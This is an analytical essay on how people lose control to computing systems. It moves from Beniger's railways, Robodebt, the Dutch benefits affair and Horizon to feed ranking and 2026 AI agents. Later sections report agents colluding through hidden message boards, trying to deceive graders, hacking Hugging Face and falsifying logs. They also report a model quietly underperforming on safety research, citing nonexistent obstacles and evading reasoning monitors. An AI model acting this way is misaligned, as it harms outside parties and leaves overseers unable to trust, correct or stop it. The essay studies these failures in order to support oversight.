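Pilots and missile-warning officers supervise the computers they use, but most people more often deal with computers run by someone else, such as a benefits office or a social network. The sociologist James Beniger argued in *The Control Revolution* (1986) that modern information technology developed to serve large organisations, because it let them manage goods and people that moved too fast or too far for anyone to oversee in person.

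### How the railways regained control of their trains

Beniger wrote that before industrialisation, even the largest economies ran at the pace of people, draught animals, wind and water. Steam then sped up the movement of goods before anyone had better ways to track them, which caused a "crisis of control". The publisher's description in Monoskop's *James R. Beniger* mentions fatal train wrecks and freight cars lost for months.

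The Western Railroad, between Worcester, Massachusetts, and Albany, New York, ran trains in both directions on a single track, so they could pass each other only at sidings. If three trains a day go each way and each must pass all three coming towards it, they meet nine times. With six each way, they meet 36 times. A conductor in 1841 had no way to learn that an oncoming train was late. On 5 October that year, two passenger trains met head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring 17 others, according to Wikipedia's *List of rail accidents (before 1880)*.

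The company responded by changing how it handled information. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a short summary of Beniger's account, lists synchronised watches, three regional offices with clear lines of authority, and fixed rules for collecting reports and making decisions, none of which slowed the trains or improved their brakes.

The telegraph later let railways change their plans during the day. In 1851 Charles Minot, superintendent of the Erie Railroad, was on a train waiting for another that was running late. He telegraphed ahead to have the other train held at a station and ordered his own to proceed. The engine driver refused to trust a telegram, so Minot drove the train himself. Daniel McCallum, who ran the Erie a few years later, observed that the superintendent of a 50-mile line could know every employee personally, but that this was hopeless on a 500-mile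 line. He split the railway into divisions and demanded daily reports from each.

Beniger thought such methods restored the control that industry had lost, and he saw computers as a continuation of them. In the passages collected in Whiki's *Beniger 1986*, he adds that control returned "with increasing centralization" after people had lost it at more local levels. The railway, for example, gained a great deal of control over its trains when Minot's driver lost the right to decide when it was safe to go.

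*Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025) argues that the US Army had developed divisions, written regulations and regular reports decades before the railways did, and that army engineers brought them to the Western Railroad. George Whistler, who designed the railroad's reforms after the accidents, had been an army engineer. If so, distance and size created the need for such methods before steam did. This weakens Beniger's explanation of why the methods arose, but not the claim that large organisations gain control by processing information. Shalizi's largely admiring review, *The Control Revolution*, notes that Beniger's book deals almost entirely with the United States and does not discuss computerisation in detail.

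Beniger also observed that when organisations have more information than they can handle, they rely on rationalization, a term he took from the sociologist Max Weber and suggested defining as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". A form with ten boxes, for example, leaves out everything about a person that does not fit in them. This saves work, but it can do serious harm if the missing information matters and the person has no power to restore it.

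### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ignored when people had earned their money, although many Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual figure. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply other proof, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

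Suppose a student has no income and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, then works for the next 13 at A$2,000 a fortnight. The software averages the annual total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and treats the student as having hidden that amount in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although the student owes nothing. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system that responds only to the annual total cannot treat this student differently from one who did earn A$1,000 every fortnight.

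Staff had previously checked such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. The department had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and in 2016 it began sending about that many letters a week. People now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from five or six years earlier. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The debts averaged about A$4,000 a person, a large sum for someone on benefits but too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

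Several people could have stopped the scheme before it reached the public. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it continued until November 2019. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled repeatedly that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to a higher authority or apply the rulings to anyone else. A test case in the Federal Court forced the government to concede that such debts were unlawful. It agreed to settle a class action in 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

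The royal commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Albanese quotes it in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had done nothing effective to hinder it. The commission also found that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A clerk with the student's file would have seen that the job started after the benefits ended. But the software did its division correctly, using a formula that officials had chosen.

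### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and how officials received a score without the reasons for it. Officials therefore could not check the score, and applicants could not dispute it.

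The worst harm came after the selection. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. A family could lose €10,000 over a missing receipt for €500. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, so the model did not select every victim. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom had lost jobs, homes or marriages.

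Officials, ministers, members of parliament and judges all had the power to end this. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of parents, and one of the authority's lawyers warned that it had acted unlawfully. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded in December 2020 that the administration, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

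### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office used data from its Horizon computer system as evidence in court. Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, kept the accounts of post office branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any cash that Horizon showed to be missing. Software faults caused some of these shortfalls when no cash was actually missing. In one fault, named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 transfer. Each further press of the key recorded it again, leaving the accounts £24,000 short.

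Subpostmasters often saw at once that something was wrong, but they could not inspect the underlying records. To begin a new accounting period, they had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt. Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

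More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved data from the Post Office's Horizon system, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office. *Computer Weekly* reported on seven subpostmasters' complaints in 2009, and investigators hired by the Post Office found faults in 2013. The prosecutions had largely stopped by 2015. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that the early system had not been remotely robust. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions only in 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous.

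The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu had known, or should have known, that the early system could make errors. The Post Office had still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by then, and at least 13 may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

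### Fast accusations and slow corrections

Wiener's argument from speed explains little about these three failures, because the people in charge had years to act and received repeated warnings. Computing mattered mainly because it made accusations easy to produce. Australia went from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week, but finding an old payslip took as long as before, and tribunals still heard appeals one at a time.

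Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 5% of them wrong. Its appeals office can correct 50 a week, so it keeps up. At 52,000 decisions a week, the same error rate means 2,600 wrong ones, and the office falls behind by 2,550 every week. This assumes that everyone with a wrong decision appeals. If most people pay instead of appealing because they assume the computer is right, the queue stays short, and managers may take that as evidence that the system works.

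Information technology strengthened government agencies' ability to act on people far more than their ability to learn whether they were right. Beniger's claim that a society's ability to maintain control is directly proportional to the development of its information technology is therefore too simple. The agencies also failed to get what they wanted from the technology. Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to save money, but the royal commission estimated that it cost over half a billion Australian dollars more than it saved.

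### How a ranking system chooses what people see

Ranking systems on social networks may influence what people want, whereas an agency that can take someone's money usually leaves that decision to them. The supply of information has grown far faster than people's capacity to read it, so someone or something has to select what they see. A person who never sees that the local school may close cannot decide to try to save it. Chin and colleagues count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way to lose control, and this could happen even to someone who is free to pursue any goal they like.

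Most feeds rank posts by predicting what the user will do. A program estimates the probability that the user will like, share or answer each post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. The score had about ten terms, and the largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. The terms for likes, reposts and replies were

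0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply)

If nobody is likely to repost it, a post that the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.1% chance of answering scores 0.064 on these terms. A second post, with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.28. If the other terms are equal, the second post ranks higher in the feed, although the user is a fifth as likely to like it. This part of the formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight. X has since replaced the system, but predicting engagement is still the usual way to rank posts.

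People do not always want to see what they respond to. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in early 2023 about posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political choices.

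### Effects on exposure and on opinion

The largest experiments on whether feeds change opinions took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics designed them with Meta, which owns both networks, and published the results in 2023. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

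Facebook users with the chronological feed spent less time on the site and saw more political posts than users with the algorithmic feed. They also saw about two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources, but around half as much uncivil language. Despite these differences, the experiment found no significant effect on how polarised users were or what they knew about politics.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a similar number of Facebook users. These users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but again their opinions did not detectably change. In a third experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes changed, and the team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

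These results count against the idea that a feed can quickly change someone's political views. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of such feeds, because the participants had already used the algorithm for a long time and everyone around them kept using it. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced unreliable news in the ordinary feed. For part of the study, therefore, the comparison group did not have Facebook's normal algorithm.

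Experiments on X have since found effects on opinion. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, so they did not need the company's permission. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 volunteers used it for ten days. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared the size of this effect to roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

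These findings conflict less than they seem to. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small for the like-minded-sources experiment to have ruled out. The extension also targeted hostile posts directly, while the Meta studies changed the whole feed or a broad category of sources. Nobody knows whether the effect of the ten-day experiment would last.

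In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. They also became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other side did not change significantly.

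People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. While it was on, it had shown users more conservative activists, and some users had followed them and kept following them afterwards. This may help explain why the Meta studies, which only took the algorithm away, found so little. It also bears on whether people can take back a task they have handed to a machine. An X user can return to the chronological feed with one click, but the accounts in it may still reflect what the algorithm showed them.

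A shift of a few points is far from a loss of the ability to set one's own goals, and newspapers and neighbours also change people's minds. But newspaper readers usually know which paper they have bought, while users of a feed cannot see what it left out. The feed's owner can also change the selection for millions of them overnight without telling anyone.

### Do algorithms rule?

The philosopher John Danaher (2016) called government by such systems "algocracy" and thought it threatened the legitimacy of public decisions. He argued that people who must obey a decision should be able to take part in making it and to understand the reasons for it, and that reliance on algorithms can deprive them of both. He did not regard this as inevitable. In a passage that Ratti quotes, he notes that people can choose beforehand what patterns a data-mining program looks for and review its recommendations,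 or leave the matter to the machine.

Dionysios Demetis and Allen Lee (2018) argued that people and technology have begun to swap roles, so that technology now uses people as its instruments. Their main example was the night of 7 October 2016, when the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes in largely automated trading. Their description might also fit subpostmasters, who had to accept Horizon's figures before opening for business.

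Yet owners and officials chose what these systems were for, and changed them when they wished. Meta altered its ranking for an election. In February 2023, according to the newsletter *Platformer*, X's engineers greatly increased the reach of Elon Musk's posts after one by President Biden had attracted more attention. Australia needed only an administrative decision to stop raising debts from averages alone. The lack of public understanding that worries Danaher also had a different cause in the Australian case. The calculation was a division by 26, which anyone can follow, but the public could not see that it was unlawful because officials had kept the legal advice to themselves.

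The reply is less complete for systems that learn. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful" exchanges between friends and family. Employees warned that the change had rewarded outrage instead, according to internal documents published by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021. Like Wiener's factory owner, who chose maximum output, the company had chosen the objective but not that result. It could still change the formula, but whether it did depended on how much engagement it was willing to give up.

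In all these cases, the people affected and the organisation in charge would answer the five questions differently. Benefit recipients and subpostmasters noticed the errors first but could not stop the systems, while the officials and directors who could have stopped them at any time ignored or hid the evidence. Taking the task back from the computer was easy in Australia, where staff could again ask for actual pay records. It has been harder at the Post Office, which was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025 because the replacement project was late and over budget.

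Most of the control that people lost went to organisations. The agencies gained the power to demand money without proving that anyone owed it, and the platforms' owners gained influence over what hundreds of millions of people see. Control moved towards the centre, as it did on the railways Beniger described. But a railway's head office soon heard about a collision, while a benefits agency could go for years without counting the people it had wronged.

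Courts, journalists and voters eventually took back some of that control, mainly by forcing organisations to reveal how they reached their decisions. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended making this routine, with a clear route to appeal against automated decisions, a body with the power to audit them, plain explanations of how they work, and published rules that outside experts can examine. Since 2023, European law has also given users of the largest platforms the right to a feed that is not based on a profile of them, although they still have no say in what the platforms' ranking is designed to achieve.

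## AI agents that act without step-by-step approval

Australian officials chose the formula behind Robodebt, and anyone who saw it could have predicted its mistakes. But an AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself. Someone who asks an agent to find a cat sitter does not tell it which websites to open or how to compare the candidates. Bensinger reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this research in under five and a half minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a person.

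Agents can also pursue goals that nobody gave them. An agent that cannot finish its task in the intended way may look for a password or a way to fool whoever checks its work. These goals are means to the assigned one, so the agent does not need a will of its own to pursue them.

### Task length as a measure of ability

The evaluator METR developed the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon, and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

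In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

The 27 hours are how long the work would take a person, not how long an agent runs unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent working five times as fast would need less than five and a half hours. A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success on one two-hour task was therefore little reason to trust it with another.

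The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

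Agents do much worse in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents could handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability.

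Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert might do the same task in a tenth of the time. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score. In a test that required more judgement, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon is therefore a better measure of how quickly agents are improving than of how much people can safely leave to them.

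### How closely people watch

How long an agent works alone depends on its users as well as its ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Half of its turns, the stretches of work between one human message and the next, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew quickly, with one in a thousand lasting more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

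New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to supervising the agent, and the interruptions suggest that at least some were still paying attention.

Requiring approval may add little protection. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. This high rate could reflect automation complacency, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so users may have read them and still accepted them. Planting a few harmful requests would show whether users were reading them.

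Anthropic's study also estimated that people were involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions through its programming interface, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude did the classifying and could not see every safeguard that customers had built. At the 0.8% rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. None of these data are later than March 2026, so they predate the much more capable models released that summer and autumn.

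Checking an agent's finished work instead of each step is also difficult. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed an automatic test.

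### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

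OpenAI had an earlier warning. It later said that agents had been leaving one another messages on unsanctioned boards during training since May. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over an internal system that supplied them with software, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. Staff investigated the outage, paused several evaluations, and switched to a clean copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

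Tens of thousands of agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit specified weaknesses in software. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it by 13 July, roughly ten a minute.

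Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They could have submitted those answers for a perfect score, because OpenAI was not checking how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that a grader would inspect the record of their actions, so they spent the following days trying to deceive that grader. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the group could learn.

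The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for files stored there that might reveal how the grading worked. On 10 July one agent found valid login details exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it gained access to files on the company's servers, and about 11 hours later another agent could run programs there. About 700 agents took part. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group.

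At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI says agents continued to compromise its own systems after that.

This was a failure of goals as well as containment. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But it had also trained and tested them on scores, which gave them a reason to get around that rule. Wiener's factory owner made a similar mistake by asking for maximum output instead of profit, though the agents, unlike his bottling line, also recruited other agents.

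The investigation shows how hard it is for people to reconstruct what agents do. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need more than 100 hours to read a single record and almost 70 working years to read them all. They instead used about $400,000 worth of analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also inserted false entries in about 7% of the records, although all those the investigators found were small tests.

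### Pauses, new tests and a second escape

According to Bensinger, OpenAI paused some model development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor its models, and told members of Congress that it was developing automatic shutdown. It also created a test based on the incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI began monitoring all outside customers' sessions in which Astra uses tools.

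In a second episode, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot on the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

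That response was far better than the one in July. Stopping the Hugging Face attack within two and a half hours of the first access to its files would have ended it almost nine hours before any agent could run programs there. But the stop took ten times as long as the alert. An agent that could do serious damage in an hour would have finished while staff were still dealing with the alert, which is a good reason to automate the shutdown.

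The improvement in the models did not last either. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more likely to carry on without permission and less reliable at reporting what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Persistence helps an agent get past obstacles, but some of those obstacles are rules, so training that makes an agent more useful can easily make it more dangerous too.

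### Agents that quietly do less

An agent can also undermine its users' goals by doing too little. In August, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles. One project made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's November report, Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no difference.

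Open refusals explain little of this gap, which was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed them. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also removed every case where Astra's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, said there was no evidence of a strategy. He thought it more likely that the model treated the tasks as questionable without openly refusing them.

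That explanation fits the numbers and makes deliberate sabotage less likely. The behaviour can still do harm, because a researcher who doesn't know that the agent held back may conclude that a good idea has failed. In most of these sessions the agent's reasoning contained no clear decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them as misbehaviour.

During everyday use by staff, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capability tasks. Such decisions were usually not visible, so the true rates are probably higher. OpenAI found that the gap between safety and capability tasks had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards behaviour according to a score, but could not establish exactly what caused it.

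### How much outsiders can verify

METR examined a similar detection problem at Anthropic. The company had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Nonpublic examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than published evidence suggested.

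A judgement based on an AI model's limited ability becomes outdated as that ability grows. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. However, staff said that AI contributed mostly as an assistant, not by working entirely alone.

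### Counting incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, launched in February 2026, counts posts on X that appear to show an AI system deceiving its user or acting against instructions. This category is broader than scheming because an agent may ignore an instruction that it misunderstood. *Scheming in the wild* used the same kind of evidence and found almost 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026, with about five times as many in the last month as in the first.

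General discussion on X about AI scheming grew much less over those months, so greater interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Greater use of agents could explain it. If agents misbehave half as often but do three times as much work, incidents still rise by 50%.

A count based on users' posts also favours visible failures. Users may post a screenshot when their files disappear, but they have nothing to show when an agent quietly does less. The count doesn't measure the size of an incident either. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part.

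Experts can review incidents more closely, but they too select which cases to examine. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of a METR report, states that about 25 of 44 incidents involved deception and that five could have fooled users even on closer review. METR was examining cases of misbehaviour, so these figures don't measure how often agents deceive people in general. METR's finding about a known set of tasks is more informative. On tasks that took people at least eight hours, agents had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful.

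### Faulty tests or a warning

The worst behaviour arguably came from unusual conditions. In July OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, given agents impossible tasks and let many of them run for days. In simulations with no real targets, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the rate fell substantially when the researchers stated that anything not listed was off limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor.

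These are good reasons not to apply the test results to ordinary office use. They explain what happened in July less well, because Hugging Face's servers were real and impossible tasks are common outside laboratories. OpenAI also did not contain the problem quickly. Its staff had found agents misusing an internal system, wiped it and restarted, but the agents resumed the misuse within about a day.

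In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last. The best evidence for this more worried view is that detection is getting harder. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning. When OpenAI told models to alter that reasoning in tests, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid information within its ordinary written reasoning, but this is less reassuring given that Astra can often alter its reasoning when told to. According to the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests and more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports.

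AI agents have caused real harm by acting outside their authorised tasks, and people have ended every known episode. But the known episodes would not include a lasting failure that stayed hidden, and developers' ability to detect such failures is not keeping up with what the agents can do.

### Control over the agents in 2026

Judged by the five questions, noticing is the weakest point. In early July an outage revealed what the agents were doing, and in August frustrated researchers found that agents were covertly underperforming, which monitors had missed. The alert of 20 September shows that automatic detection can work within minutes when an agent crosses a clear boundary, such as the edge of a network, but it works much less well when the agent stays inside that boundary and does poor work.

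People can stop agents, though they did so too late to protect Hugging Face. They can also still take back the work they have given to agents, but doing so is getting harder. In separate questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff. People tend to overstate such preferences when they don't have to give anything up, but a company that valued its agents this highly would lose a lot from a long pause. OpenAI's halts in August and September show that it was still willing to accept some of that loss.

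Attempts to change how agents behave have had mixed success. Developers reduced one kind of overreach between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then saw similar behaviour return in GPT-6.1. They can change the training and compare the results, but they can't yet specify a behaviour and be sure of getting it, as Boeing could when it rewrote MCAS.

For part of a weekend in July, the agents held the control that Hugging Face had lost. No one at OpenAI wanted access to those servers or directed the attack. In most of the earlier failures in markets and public administration, by contrast, other people or organisations gained the lost control. The agents kept very little control once Hugging Face revoked their access. Hugging Face had not delegated anything to them, so it had no say over the test, the safeguards or the decision to restart.

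Outsiders' ability to judge such risks still depends on the developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it and check whether the planned remedies would work. In July's case, OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded its safeguards and remedies. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the pace of AI research but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

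## Dependence, competition and the power to slow down

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted against OpenAI's instructions. But people could also lose the power to change course even if every machine does what its owner wants, because owners may no longer be able to manage without their machines, or may fear losing to rivals who use them more freely.

### The cost of losing a machine suddenly

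People seldom switch off an important computer system to find out how much they depend on it, but many found out on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st item in a list of 20. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows.

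A crashed computer often could not download the correction, so technicians had to restart many machines by hand and delete the faulty file. Getting 97% of the crashed computers running again took about six days, more than 100 times as long as the faulty update had been available. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

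How well people coped depended on the task. At some Indian airports, staff wrote out boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines had aircraft and pilots ready to fly, but its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes, and staff could not match thousands of crews to flights by hand. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. Southwest, which did not use CrowdStrike, flew almost normally. Chin and colleagues think humanity has been resilient because of this kind of variety, since its many parts did not all fail for the same reason.

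The outage cost several times the threshold Stix and colleagues set for a loss of control, but it was brief. Everyone expected the computers back within days, so nobody had to rebuild the old way of working. Doing without the computers for good would cost far more in total, even if companies had time to prepare.

Taking a task back from a machine also gets harder the longer the machine does it. A hypothetical office hands its work to software and moves its 100 trained clerks to other jobs. It would need 40 of them to do the work by hand again. If a tenth of the remaining clerks leave each year and the office trains nobody new, only 39 are left after nine years (100 × 0.9⁹), and they are out of practice. The office can then no longer return to doing the work by hand, though nobody decided to give up that option. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the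 decline to begin before the software arrives, because people stop training for work that they think machines will soon do.

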